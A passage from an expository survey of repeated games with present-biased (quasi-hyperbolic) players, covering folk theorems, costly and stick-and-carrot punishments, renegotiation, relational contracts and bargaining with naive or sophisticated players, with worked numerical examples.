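The problem also affects efficient outcomes, in which neither player could get more without the other getting less. In a variant of the game, Chade and colleagues find one that gives player 1 about 1.08 and player 2 exactly 0.10. Players can sustain it with a β of 11/21 but not with a β of 12/21.

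These results concern payoffs as the players value them. They don't imply that weakening the bias makes any pattern of play impossible. With a β of 12/21, player 2 is still willing to accept −1 followed by 1 forever, but now values that path at 1/7 instead of 1/10. The value 1/10 therefore drops out of the set of sustainable payoffs, even though the path is still possible.

The same is true for any path, as long as δ doesn't change. Continuation payoffs depend on δ alone, so a path's continuation payoffs stay the same when β rises. Chade and colleagues prove that the set of continuation payoffs grows with β, so the available threats are at least as severe. Players with a higher β therefore give more weight to a loss that is at least as large, and every equilibrium path for more biased players is also one for less biased players. Chade and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it makes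 their surprising result less of a worry for someone interested in how players will behave rather than how they value that behavior.

### Why there is no simple lower limit

Chade and colleagues confirm that, in a class of symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, present-biased players can reach at least the outcomes that exponential players with a discount factor of βδ can reach. With a β of 1/3 and a δ of 6/7, for example, βδ is 0.29. The third example in Chade and colleagues' paper shows that this lower limit fails in general, even though the exponential players give the next round the same weight as the β–δ players and give every later round less.

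In that example, both players have a minmax payoff of 0 and can reach an equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 1. Players who discount exponentially with a δ of 1/2 can sustain a path worth exactly 0 to both.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Player 1 loses a point at first and recovers it over the following rounds. Player 2 gets nothing in the first round, so its payoffs from the second round on must be worth exactly 0 when valued from the first round. For an exponential player, they are still worth 0 when the second round arrives, so player 2 is only just willing to accept the −1.

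A present-biased player 2 will not accept this outcome. If a loss and the gains that follow it sum to 0 when player 2 evaluates them in advance, they are worth less than 0 once the loss is immediate, and player 2 can guarantee itself 0 by deviating. Changing the rounds doesn't help, because player 1 needs compensation for its initial loss, and providing it while holding player 2 at 0 requires a loss for player 2. The outcome is therefore impossible with any present bias (β < 1), however high δ is.

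In the running prisoner's dilemma, a high enough δ makes up for any fixed β. The third example shows that this does not hold for every outcome in every game. But the only outcome it rules out gives both players exactly their minmax payoffs, which few people would design an arrangement to achieve. Chade and colleagues say they can't be sure whether payoffs strictly above the minmax can become unsustainable in the same way in other games. If they can, comparing present-biased players with less patient exponential ones would not be enough to prove a folk theorem for the present-biased players.

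### The folk theorem for present-biased players

Chade and colleagues state, without writing out a proof, that the folk theorem still holds for β–δ players who use the strategies of Fudenberg and Maskin, with each minmax payoff calculated for punishers who do not randomize.

The running prisoner's dilemma shows why a fixed bias need not prevent cooperation. Suppose the players respond to a defection with a few rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. A defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each round of punishment. With a δ of 0.95, deterring an unbiased player takes two rounds of punishment, and deterring a player with a β of 0.3 takes four. As δ approaches 1, the total weight a player gives to T rounds of punishment approaches βT, so a longer punishment can offset a stronger bias. This would not work if δ were low, because later rounds would add too little.

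Bernergård proves a folk theorem for a much wider family of discount curves. He requires only that the discount factor between two successive periods rise as those periods move further into the future. A β–δ player meets this condition because the factor is βδ for the first step and δ for every later step. So does a hyperbolic player with k = 1, whose factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

Because the curves have no common formula, he measures patience by the sum of a player's discount factors over all periods. For a β–δ player who gives the present a weight of 1, that sum is 1 + W. In *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players*, Bernergård (2011) had allowed patience to be measured either by the sum over all future periods or by the discount factor between the present and the next period.

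The two measures give very different results for a fixed bias. If a player has a β of 0.6, the factor between this period and the next can never exceed 0.6, so the player never becomes fully patient by that measure, even though the sum grows without limit as δ approaches 1. For the pure hyperbola, the sum is infinite for every k, so of the two measures only the factor for the first step, 1/(1 + k), shows how steep the curve is.

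Bernergård's theorem covers both time-inconsistent players, who maximize their current preferences like the resetting player, and time-consistent players, who keep maximizing the preferences they had at the start and so behave like the updating player.

The difference matters for players who are not patient enough for the theorem to apply. The player with a β of 0.3 and a δ of 0.75, for example, has a W of 0.9, just short of the 1 that cooperation requires. If it is time-inconsistent, it falls short in every round. A time-consistent player applies β only between the first round and the rest, so from the second round on it behaves like an exponential player with a δ of 0.75, whose W is 3. Two time-consistent players with these values can't cooperate in the first round, but they can agree to start in the second.

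In a folk theorem of this kind, players can single out whoever deviated, which affects how harshly they can punish. Obara and Park study equilibria in which all players act alike after every history. In these equilibria, even the harshest punishment leaves β–δ players with more than their minmax payoff, and this remains true as δ approaches 1.

Obara and Park also extend the two-step method to players whose bias fades over several rounds. For β–δ players, one number per player is enough to describe a promise, because the discount weights are exponential from the next round on. If the bias takes longer to disappear, the method must track the next few payoffs separately and summarize only the rest in one number. They find that in the best symmetric equilibrium, under any discount curve they consider, players take the same action in every round, as exponential players would.

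### What if the players don't know the exact discount factor?

All these calculations assume that the players know β and δ and know that the others know them. This is a strong assumption, since people rarely know their partners' discounting precisely.

Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, study discount factors that change from one stage to the next. They define growing patience as all of these factors approaching 1 together. For a β–δ player, β would have to approach 1 as well, so this condition is stricter than requiring the discount weights to have a large sum. They prove that a single set of strategies can sustain a given payoff for all sufficiently patient players at once, but only as an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

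Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, require an exact equilibrium that holds for every high enough discount factor. If players can see each other's actions, this requirement rules out few payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Players can rotate among the four combinations of actions to reach any average payoffs above those of mutual defection, and respond to a deviation by defecting permanently. Everyone then strictly prefers to comply, so their exact patience doesn't matter as long as it is high enough.

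Cavounidis and colleagues use exponential discounting, but their reasoning also applies to steady cooperation between present-biased players. In the running game, any player with a β of at least 0.3 and a δ of at least 0.77 has a W above 1. Partners who know only that they both meet these minimums can therefore rely on grim trigger.

Some arrangements require more precise knowledge of how players discount. In some games, the harshest punishment requires the punishers to choose their actions at random. A player randomizes only if it is indifferent between the actions, so if one gives a lower payoff today, later payoffs must make up the difference exactly. The size of those later payoffs depends on the discount factor, and for a β–δ player it would depend on β too. A punishment designed for a β of 0.6 would not leave a player with a β of 0.61 indifferent. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore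 allow punishers to randomize only among actions that give them the same payoff in the current round. This can raise the lowest payoff to which they can hold a deviator, but the folk theorem still holds with that change.

Uncertainty about patience limits cooperation more when players can't see what their partners did. In one example, two players observe only a public signal, such as a market price. The signal is high with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. If very patient players never randomize and split the payoff equally, each can get at most 1 point. They can raise this to about 1.04 by occasionally defecting on purpose, because one player's defection makes a simultaneous defection by the other much easier to detect. But this again requires exact indifference, so it fails if the players don't know the discount factor precisely. If each player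 receives only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, permanent defection is the only outcome that holds for all high discount factors.

When players see only public signals of each other's actions, Kim and Li prove their result with a version of the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. They warn that this proof may not extend to time-inconsistent players, such as those with present bias, because the sets it relies on need not grow as players become more patient. Their proof for players who see each other's actions constructs the strategies directly, and it does extend.

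## Will a present-biased player carry out a punishment that costs it something?

Under grim trigger, punishing a defector is also the most rewarding choice in the current round, so present bias can't weaken the punishment. The bias matters when the punisher has to give up immediate reward, as when a firm sells below cost to hurt a rival that broke an agreement.

### A punishment with a price

Suppose a player in the running prisoner's dilemma can answer a defection with a harsh action that gives it −3 in that round, 4 points less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If it punishes, both players go back to cooperating and get 3 in every later round. Otherwise, they defect for good and get 1 in each. By punishing, the player therefore gives up 4 points now and gains 2 in each later round, which it values at 2W. It punishes if W is at least 2, whereas grim trigger only requires W to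 be at least 1.

With a δ of 0.75, an unbiased player weighs a gain of 6 against the cost of 4, and punishes. A sophisticated player with a β of 0.5 weighs 3 against 4 and doesn't, although it would cooperate under grim trigger. (This example and the other figures for the running game in this section are original calculations.)

| β | Largest cost it plans to bear | Largest cost it will bear when the time comes | Cooperates under grim trigger? |
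|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | No |

The second column is the same for every player because β cancels out while the punishment is still in the future. A naive player with a β of 0.5 would sincerely threaten a punishment that costs it 4. A sophisticated player with the same β knows it won't carry out the threat, and so does a partner who knows its β.

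Cooperation can survive without this punishment, because the threat of permanent mutual defection is enough to deter a player with a β of 0.5. But if one player defects by mistake, biased players can't return to cooperation and get a payoff of 1 in every later round, while unbiased players lose 4 once and then recover. This fits the finding of *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* that present bias harms forgiving strategies more than grim trigger.

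A slightly higher δ would be enough here if the player had only one chance to punish, because with a β of 0.5 it is willing to give up 4 points once δ reaches 0.8. If it can also punish a round later, waiting saves it 4 points now but lowers its payoff in the next round by 6, from 3 to −3. It then punishes immediately only if 6βδ is at least 4. With a β of 0.5, no δ below 1 is high enough, so a deadline for punishing can matter more than a high δ.

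Present bias makes punishers less willing to give up points to punish, and it also means that offenders need harsher punishments. A defector gains 2 points now, so a one-round punishment deters it only if the loss in that round, weighted by βδ, is at least 2. At a δ of 0.75, the loss has to be 2.67 points for an unbiased offender and 5.33 for one with a β of 0.5. If the punisher loses one point for each point it takes away, an unbiased punisher facing an unbiased offender gives up 2.67 points to gain 6, while a biased punisher facing a biased offender would have to give up 5.33 to gain 3.

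One remedy is to reward the punisher. Suppose the offender must cooperate alone for two rounds after the punishment, giving the punisher 5 in each, before both return to mutual cooperation. A punisher with a β of 0.5 then values its later gains at 4.31, so it is willing to give up the 4 points. With only one such round, it would value those gains at 3.75, which is not enough. The offender accepts these terms if refusing leads to permanent defection, because refusing gains it 1 point at first but loses it later payoffs that it values at 1.88.

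### Stick and carrot

In many games, though not the prisoner's dilemma, players can do each other more harm than they do in the one-round equilibrium. For example, competing firms can flood the market until they all lose money. Abreu studied such punishments for exponential discounters and found that the harshest one can be simple. Everyone suffers for a short time (the stick) and then returns to the best arrangement available (the carrot). If anyone refuses to take part, the punishment starts again.

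Obara and Park ask how this changes for other discount curves. In the equilibria they study, all players act alike, so the offender and its victims go through the same punishment. For β–δ players, a one-round stick followed by a constant carrot still gives the harshest possible punishment.

How harsh that is depends on whether the players will accept the stick. Let π(a) be the payoff to each player if all of them choose action a in the stick round, and π*(a) the most a player could get in that round by choosing something else. A player that deviates gains π*(a) − π(a) now. In the next round it faces the stick again instead of enjoying the carrot, and from then on its payoffs are the same as if it had complied. It therefore accepts the stick if

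π*(a) − π(a) ≤ βδ × (carrot − π(a))

To make the punishment as harsh as possible, the players set the carrot as low as this condition allows. A player who considers defecting from the original arrangement sees the whole punishment as lying in the future, so it weighs the stick and the carrot by δ alone. The average value of the punishment is then (1 − δ)π(a) + δ × carrot, and substituting the lowest acceptable carrot gives

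π(a) + (π*(a) − π(a))/β

The players choose the stick a that minimizes this expression. Obara and Park state the result in the limit as δ approaches 1. For β–δ players, δ cancels out, so the same value holds at any δ high enough for the players to keep to the carrot.

If β is 1, the expression reduces to π*(a), and its minimum is the minmax payoff. Any present bias raises the minimum above that.

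### Two firms that set quantities

In one example, two firms can each produce up to 12 units at a cost of 12 per unit. They sell at a price of 24 minus their total output, so if both produce q, each earns (12 − 2q)q. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3 and earns 18. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If a rival produces 12, a firm's best response is to produce nothing and earn 0, which is its minmax payoff.

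For these firms the formula simplifies to 144(1 − β)/(9 − 8β). The table shows the harshest punishments as δ approaches 1. In that limit the single stick round has almost no effect on the average, so the punishment's value is the carrot payoff.

| β | Output of each firm in the stick round | Profit in the stick round | Profit in every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −144 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | −32 | 8 |
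| 0.8 | 6.5 | −6 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 14.4 |

A slight present bias causes most of the loss in how severe a punishment can be. With a β of 0.9, the lowest payoff that a punishment can impose already rises halfway from 0 to the 16 that the firms would earn by competing normally. With a β of 0.5, it is barely below 16.

In the introduction to Obara and Park's 2015 working paper, the punishment payoff rises with β, but in the body it falls. The formula supports the body. The gain π*(a) − π(a) is never negative, so dividing it by a larger β lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

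The stick also becomes much milder as β falls, and the gap between stick and carrot shrinks from 144 to less than 3. Firms with a β of 0.9 could still use the stick of −144, but because each would gain 144 by refusing to take part, it would accept the stick only in return for a carrot of 16. The firms would then lose a great deal in one round and return to the profits of normal competition, which would not deter a patient firm. With a β of 0.5, the carrot would have to be 144, but each firm can earn at most 18.

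Obara and Park explain the narrower gap by comparing how two selves see the punishment. Suppose the firms soften the stick by 1 point and lower the carrot so that the self facing the stick is no better or worse off. If β is 0.5, that self counts later profits at half weight, so the carrot must fall by 2 points. The self one round earlier, which decides whether to defect, gives both changes equal weight because both lie in its future, so it now expects a worse punishment. The stick doesn't disappear, because a milder stick has the rival producing less, which makes it more profitable for a firm to deviate from the punishment. Only this second effect operates on unbiased firms, so they use the most extreme stick available.

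Weaker punishments matter most to firms of moderate patience. A firm earning 18 can gain 2.25 by producing more than agreed. The table gives the lowest δ, calculated from Obara and Park's conditions, at which two such firms can keep earning 18 each.

| | Threat of normal competition for good | Harshest stick and carrot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The harsher punishment helps both pairs of firms, but the unbiased pair gains almost twice as much from it. Very patient firms can earn 18 either way. For them, Obara and Park's result changes the worst equilibrium outcome but not the best.

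### Why some punishments go in cycles

A β–δ player applies extra discounting only between the current round and the next. For players whose bias fades over several rounds, Obara and Park show that the worst punishment may fluctuate forever.

Suppose that a player discounts the next round by some factor and everything after it by a further 20 per cent, with δ close to 1. The self facing the stick then values a point in the next round as much as 1.25 points in the round after that. The self one round earlier values points in those two rounds equally, because both are distant. If the others raise the payoff right after the stick by 1 point and lower the following round's payoff by 1.25 points, the self facing the stick is as willing to accept it as before, but the earlier self expects a harsher punishment. A constant carrot therefore no longer gives the harshest punishment the players can arrange.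 This doesn't work with β–δ discounting, because both selves compare those two rounds using δ alone.

The later selves also have to accept their low payoffs, and they too favour the next round. In the case Obara and Park work out, profits start low, jump above a steady level, drift down to below it over several rounds, and then jump again. Obara and Park compare this pattern to Edgeworth cycles, in which prices fall step by step as firms undercut each other, then jump back up.

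Players would find it hard to coordinate on such a pattern, and they don't have to. Obara and Park also consider "forgiving" punishments, in which payoffs never fall once the punishment has begun. Among these, the harshest is again a one-round stick followed by a constant carrot, and the result depends only on the player's weights on the present and the next round, as shares of the total. An observer who saw only forgiving punishments could not tell a β–δ player from one whose bias fades gradually. The difference could show up between learning programs, because a learner that averages many exponentials has a bias that fades gradually. In theory, the harshest punishment for a population of patient learners of this type is not forgiving.

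Harsh punishments become possible again when play is more frequent, but not when players are only more patient. If the bias fades over a fixed stretch of real time and the rounds become very short, the player weighs this round and the next almost equally. Obara and Park show that the worst forgiving punishment then approaches the minmax payoff. If the rounds keep their length and the players only become more patient, the bias between this round and the next remains, and the punishment stays above the minmax payoff.

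When players are biased towards the future (β above 1), the harshest punishment can leave a player with less than its minmax payoff. A firm will then accept a very bad round because it puts more weight on the reward that follows than its earlier self did. With a β of 1.1, the two firms could threaten each other with an average loss of about 13.

### How this fits with the folk theorem

Bernergård and Chade and colleagues hold that the folk theorem survives present bias, so patient players should be able to threaten an offender with almost its minmax payoff. For the two firms with a β of 0.5, that payoff would be close to 0, yet Obara and Park's limit is 14.4. Both results are right because they concern different kinds of punishment. The folk theorem allows punishments aimed at one player, which work without the offender's help. In Obara and Park's equilibria, the offender must flood the market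 along with its rival and lose money. It will do so only for a reward, which makes the punishment milder.

Suppose one firm breaks the agreement and the other responds by producing 12 units. The offender's best response is to produce nothing and earn 0, so it needs no other reason to comply. The punisher also earns 0 because the price now equals its cost, but it could earn 36 by cutting its output to 6. It therefore needs a reason to continue, and the players can provide one by favouring it afterwards.

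For example, suppose both firms have a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.995. The punisher floods the market for about 460 rounds, and then the firms share the joint profit of 36, with 20 for the punisher and 16 for the offender. If the punisher stops early, the roles are reversed and it becomes the offender. In the first round, the punisher gives up 36 points and values its later advantage at about 41, so it carries out the punishment. The offender's average payoff is 1.6. The punishment is unrealistically long for real firms, but the example shows that a high enough δ can push a biased offender's average payoff far below 14.4.

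The reward for the punisher is essential. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategies, both players punish each other at the same time. Here, both firms would produce 12 and lose 144 each. A firm that stopped would gain 144 at once and lose at most 162 later (−144 instead of 18 in one round), which it weights by less than β. So if β is below 0.89, the firm refuses to punish at every δ. Chade and colleagues say that Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies still work for β–δ players, but in this game that can be true only of the strategies designed for larger groups, which reward those who punished.

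Whether present bias softens punishments therefore depends on what the players can observe and do. If they can identify the offender, punish it alone and reward the punisher later, the bias does not soften punishments if they are patient enough. If everyone sees only that someone cheated, or if every punishment hits all the players equally, Obara and Park's limit better describes the outcome.

### The temptation to forgive early

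The players may also agree to cancel a punishment. After a defection under grim trigger, both expect to get 1 in every later round, and both would gain by returning to cooperation and getting 3. If they expect to agree to do this, the threat won't deter defection. Unbiased players face this problem too, and stick-and-carrot punishments are equally vulnerable because all the players would prefer to skip the stick phase. Theorists call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if the players would never jointly want to replace it. Bernheim and Ray's version, internal consistency, requires that no continuation of an equilibrium be better for all the players than another continuation of the same equilibrium.

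In the prisoner's dilemma, players can be willing to carry out a punishment if the victim profits from it. Suppose a defector must do penance by cooperating for one round while the victim defects, and the penance restarts if the defector refuses. The victim gets 5 points in that round, so it has no reason to skip the penance. An unbiased defector with a δ of 0.75 gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round. It values that loss at 2.25 points, so the penance deters it. It would also do the penance if it ever had to, because refusing gains it 1 point now and leads to the same loss in the next round.

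With a β of 0.5, no penance of a fixed length works at this δ. One or two rounds are too short to deter a defection (two rounds make the defector lose 1.97, just less than the 2 it gains). Three rounds are long enough to deter one, but the offender won't begin the penance. If it waits a round, it gains 1 point now and loses 3 points three rounds later, a loss it values at only 0.63. The players could make it begin by threatening permanent defection, but both would want to cancel such a threat.

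The difficulty disappears when the players are more patient. With a δ of 0.9 and the same β, two rounds of penance deter a defection and are short enough that the offender will begin them. But the unbiased players needed only one round and a δ of 0.75, so at moderate patience, present bias can rule out a punishment that no player would have wanted to renegotiate.

### Contracts with present-biased parties

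A binding contract can make a present-biased player carry out a punishment it would otherwise refuse. The player with a β of 0.5 refused to give up 4 points for a gain it valued at 3. It would have punished if failing to do so meant losing a deposit of slightly more than 1 point. It would have agreed to that deposit a round earlier, when it still thought punishing was worthwhile. But the offender would gladly release it from the contract when the time came to punish, so the deposit works only if the two players can't cancel it by agreement.

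*Renegotiation and Dynamic Inconsistency* (Cetemen, Feng and Urgun, 2022) studies long-term contracts that the parties can cancel by agreement. A principal, such as a company's board, hires an agent, such as a chief executive, whose effort it can't observe. Either may discount non-exponentially, and both foresee how their preferences will change. The principal can propose a new contract at any time, and the old one stays in force if the agent refuses. Cetemen and colleagues treat the contract as a game among all the present and future selves of both parties, and prove that a renegotiation-proof contract exists under fairly general conditions.

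Cetemen and colleagues find that the agent's inconsistency matters much less than the principal's. To get effort today, the principal has to motivate only today's agent, and it can do so by tying pay to current results, much as it would for a time-consistent agent. The principal's own inconsistency is harder to handle because the self that designs the contract must allow for changes its later selves will want. If the principal has β–δ preferences and the contract has an end date, effort and incentives reverse direction near the end, whereas they move steadily in one direction if the principal is time-consistent or the contract has no end date. A board may be present-biased even if none of its members is. Cetemen and colleagues cite work by Jackson and Yariv showing that a group that decides unanimously can behave this way when each member discounts exponentially.

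A relational contract is one that courts can't enforce and that the parties keep only because they value the relationship, so it relies on the same incentives as repeated cooperation. Buckenmaier, Englmaier and Fahn, in *Relational Contracts With Present-Biased Preferences*, consider an employer with ordinary preferences and a present-biased worker whose effort both can see but neither can prove in court. If the worker is naive, the employer offers a choice between two contracts in every period, a "real" one that the worker takes now and a "virtual" one that the worker wrongly expects to take in future.

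The virtual contract makes the relationship look more valuable than it is, so the worker will do more to keep it. For example, a worker with a W of 1.5 who expects to earn 2 points a period more than elsewhere will accept effort that costs up to 3 points. If the virtual contract raises that expected gain to 3 points, the worker will accept a cost of up to 4.5. The employer can therefore get more effort from a naive worker than from a sophisticated one. When the relationship produces little surplus, the worker benefits too, because the extra effort makes the relationship more productive. When it produces a large surplus, the employer moves pay into the virtual contract, which the worker never chooses, and the worker ends up with less.

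*Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2016) has the same pair of contracts, which the employer can use to leave a naive worker with less than the worker could have earned elsewhere. If the employment has a known end, the exploitation decreases over the worker's career, presumably because the worker has fewer future periods left to misjudge. An abstract of another version, *Long-term Employment Relations when Agents Are Present-biased*, adds that the employer offers sophisticated workers the same contracts as time-consistent workers. That version leaves out hidden effort, so a sophisticated worker's bias neither gives the employer a way to exploit the worker nor creates a new problem for the employer.

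Longer relationships can also limit the harm. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) finds that the welfare loss from naive present bias vanishes as the contract between a consumer and a firm covers more periods. This holds whichever side has the bargaining power, and even if the consumer can't commit to staying. Exploitation is still possible, since a contract can waste very little and still give most of the surplus to one side. But the loss remains if the firm doesn't know how biased the consumer is, or if the consumer can sign contracts with other firms at the same time.

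## What happens when players do not foresee their own bias?

In the costly-punishment example, a naive player with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.75 sincerely plans to answer a defection with a harsh action that costs it 4 points, because it expects a gain of 6 from restoring cooperation. When the time comes, it values that gain at only 3 and refuses. (Figures without a named source in this section are original calculations.)

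### When an empty threat works

Whether the naive player's threat deters a partner depends on what the partner expects to happen if it defects. Suppose the harsh action also leaves the offender with −3, and the partner is an unbiased player with a δ of 0.45. If the partner expects permanent mutual defection, it will still defect, because it gains 2 points by defecting and values the later losses at only 1.64. One harsh round would deter it, because that round would cut its payoff from 3 to −3, a loss it values at 2.7.

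If the partner believes the threat, it never defects, so the player never has to punish and the two cooperate as they would if the threat were real. But a partner who knows the player's β expects mutual defection instead of the harsh round, so it defects. The naive player gets 0 in that round, does not carry out the punishment it had expected to, and gets 1 from then on.

To exploit the threat, the partner needs to know that the player is biased, but not whether the player knows it. Similarly, for the welfare loss to vanish in the long-term contracts that Gottlieb and Zhang study, firms need to know how biased their customers are, but not how naive.

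A more patient partner would not defect even if it knew the threat was empty. With a δ of 0.75, it values the losses from the milder fallback, permanent defection, at 6 points, three times its gain from defecting. Empty threats are therefore dangerous mainly with partners that this fallback does not deter.

A naive player can also fail to punish because it keeps putting it off. With a β of 0.7, the player values the gain from punishing at 4.2 and would punish if it had only one chance. Without a deadline, it would rather wait a round, because waiting loses it 6 points that it values at only 3.15. In the next round it faces the same choice and waits again.

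A sophisticated player with the same β and a fixed plan delays punishment for six rounds at most. Punishing now is worth 0.2 points more to it than never punishing, and punishing n rounds from now is worth 1.4 × 0.75ⁿ points more than never punishing. The second figure is larger only for delays of up to six rounds, so the player waits only if a later self will punish within that time.

### Cooperation that always starts tomorrow

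The same kind of delay can prevent cooperation itself if the partner's strategy lets cooperation resume after a defection. Suppose a naive player with a β of 0.4 and a δ of 0.75 meets a partner who plays tit-for-tat. After defecting, the player can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the partner defects, which earns the player 0. The table shows how the player values three plans.

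| Plan | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2, after defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate from this round on | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Defect now, cooperate from the next round on | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Defect in every round | 6.2 | 2.2 |

In round 1, the player defects and plans to make up for it in round 2. In round 2, it prefers to wait until round 3. It faces the same choice in every later round, so it defects forever, even though it ranked that plan last at the start.

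Under grim trigger, the same player cooperates. One defection ends cooperation for good, so the middle plan is not available, and the player values cooperating at 6.6 and defecting at 6.2. A sophisticated player makes the same comparison, so naivety makes no difference here. Procrastination therefore adds to the harm that present bias does to forgiving strategies.

*Doing it Now, Later, or Never* (Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest form of this ranking of plans. A smoker would rather quit tomorrow than today, but would rather quit today than never. Each day's self gets 2 if the smoker quits on a later day, 1 if the smoker quits that day and 0 if the smoker never quits. A naive smoker always plans to quit later, and so never quits.

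When players foresee their own bias, no fixed plan is stable, as with the sophisticated learner whose task had no deadline. Each self would rather have a later self quit, but would quit now if no later self would. Randomizing solved the problem for that learner, but this game has no exact equilibrium even if the selves randomize.

This difficulty arises because the smoker values quitting in a hundred days as much as quitting tomorrow. In the punishment example, discounting makes a long delay unattractive, so a fixed schedule can work. Cingiz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using an approximate equilibrium, in which each self quits with a small probability ε and no self could gain more than ε by changing its choice. They also show that sophisticated decision makers stop earlier than naive ones, which extends O'Donoghue and Rabin's result to tasks without a deadline.

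### What players believe about each other's bias

With two players, each one's choice also depends on how biased it expects the other to be and on what it thinks the other believes. Haan and Hauck propose a solution called the perception-perfect outcome. Each player uses its beliefs about everyone's future bias to work out a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game as it sees it, then plays its part in that equilibrium for one period. In the next period it does the same, starting from what actually happened. The two players' actions may come from different equilibria, so the result is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

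Haan and Hauck keep the chain of beliefs about beliefs manageable by assuming that a player expects its later selves to keep its present beliefs, which rules out learning. They also assume that a player thinks its partner shares its beliefs. So if player A knows that player B will be biased, A assumes that B knows this too.

Haan and Hauck's first application is a common pool, such as a fishery. Two players share a stock of 1 over three periods. Each chooses how much to take in the first two periods, and they split the rest equally in the third. The table gives the results for a β of 0.5, a δ of 1 and a utility equal to the cube root of consumption.

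| Players | Each takes in period 1 | In period 2 | In period 3 | Value to each in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.298 | 0.149 | 0.053 | not comparable |
| Naive about both | 0.403 | 0.086 | 0.011 | 1.070 |
| Sophisticated about both | 0.411 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 1.065 |
| Naive about self, sophisticated about the other | 0.478 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.984 |

The players in the last row use up 96 per cent of the stock in period 1. Each expects to be patient later but expects its rival to be greedy. It predicts that in period 2 it will take 22 per cent of whatever remains and its rival will take 62 per cent, so it takes as much as it can in period 1. In period 2, each actually takes 44 per cent of the little that remains.

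Sophisticated players do slightly worse than players who foresee neither their own bias nor their rival's, although sophistication helps a person who consumes alone. Each sophisticated player expects the rival to squander the stock and so has a reason to consume it first. Haan and Hauck compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Players in the model cannot retaliate, so it does not show whether a threat could restrain them.

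Some evidence suggests that people see others' bias more clearly than their own. Haan and Hauck cite a classroom survey by Fedyk in which students expected to finish a piece of work 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to finish 9 days before it. The average student finished 7 days before it. The survey covered only one class and one kind of task.

### Why naive bargainers may never agree

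Partners who want to cooperate often must first agree on how to share the gains. In the standard model, by Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and each rejection delays the next offer by one period. Unbiased players agree on the first offer, because the proposer offers exactly what rejecting it would be worth to the other player.

Naive players can misjudge that amount. The table compares what the proposer offers with the least the responder will accept. Both figures come from Haan and Hauck's formulas, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

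| Both players are | Offer | Least acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated about both | 0.31 | 0.31 | Immediate agreement |
| Naive about both | 0.24 | 0.24 | Immediate agreement |
| Naive about self only | 0.08 | 0.42 | No agreement, ever |
| Naive about the other only | 0.42 | 0.08 | Immediate agreement |

In the third row, the proposer makes a low offer because it expects the responder to be impatient from now on. The responder expects to be patient from the next period, so it refuses, thinking it can do much better by waiting. When the responder makes its own offer, the proposer refuses for the same reason. Haan and Hauck find that the players never agree, even if each is only slightly naive about itself, as long as each judges the other correctly. That conclusion is hard to take literally, since it requires two people to reject each other's offers forever without revising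 their opinions. Haan and Hauck accept that players who learn might instead agree after a long delay.

Present bias alone does not delay agreement in bargaining if players foresee it. In *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018) proves that when players foresee their own and each other's bias, the bargaining game has a single equilibrium under any hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and that equilibrium is efficient. Delay can occur in his model only if preferences violate present bias in certain ways, and the offers then rise gradually.

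*Time-Inconsistent Bargaining and Cross-Commitments* (2023) argues that the effect of present bias on bargaining also depends on when the rewards and costs arrive. In the breakdown above, players receive their shares as soon as they agree. If they were paid a fixed time after agreeing, and bargaining had no costs, β would reduce the value of agreeing now and of agreeing next period by the same proportion, so mistaken beliefs about β would do no harm.

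### Knowing that a partner is naive

An earlier approach by Sarafidis, "naive backward induction", lets a sophisticated player know that its partner is naive. The naive player wrongly expects that it will be consistent later, and assumes that its partner expects this too.

Haan and Hauck give an example where the two approaches lead to different choices. Player A can take 10 points now or let player B decide. B can then choose 24 points for A and 9 for itself, paid one period later, or leave the choice to its later self. The later self can take 8 points immediately, with 2 for A, or wait another period for 11, with 5 for A. Both players have a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, so B's later self will take the 8.

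If B is naive, it expects to wait for the 11 and leaves the choice open. If A knows this, it foresees getting 2 and takes the 10. Under the perception-perfect outcome, A knows that B will be biased but assumes that B is aware of it and will play safe by choosing the 9. A expects 24 points, worth 12 to it now, so it hands the decision to B and ends up with 2. Sarafidis's assumption seems better suited to partners who talk to each other, because a student who hears a classmate promise to finish three weeks early learns what the classmate believes about himself.

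Akin (2005), in *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games*, applies naive backward induction to Rubinstein's game and also finds that two naive players who know each other's bias never agree. Against an unbiased opponent, however, a naive player does better than a sophisticated one. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9, an unbiased player who moves first has to offer a naive partner 0.24 of the pie but a sophisticated one only 0.08. The sophisticated partner accepts so little because it knows that it will be weak in later rounds too. The naive partner would reject that offer because it expects to be stronger later, so the opponent has to offer it more.

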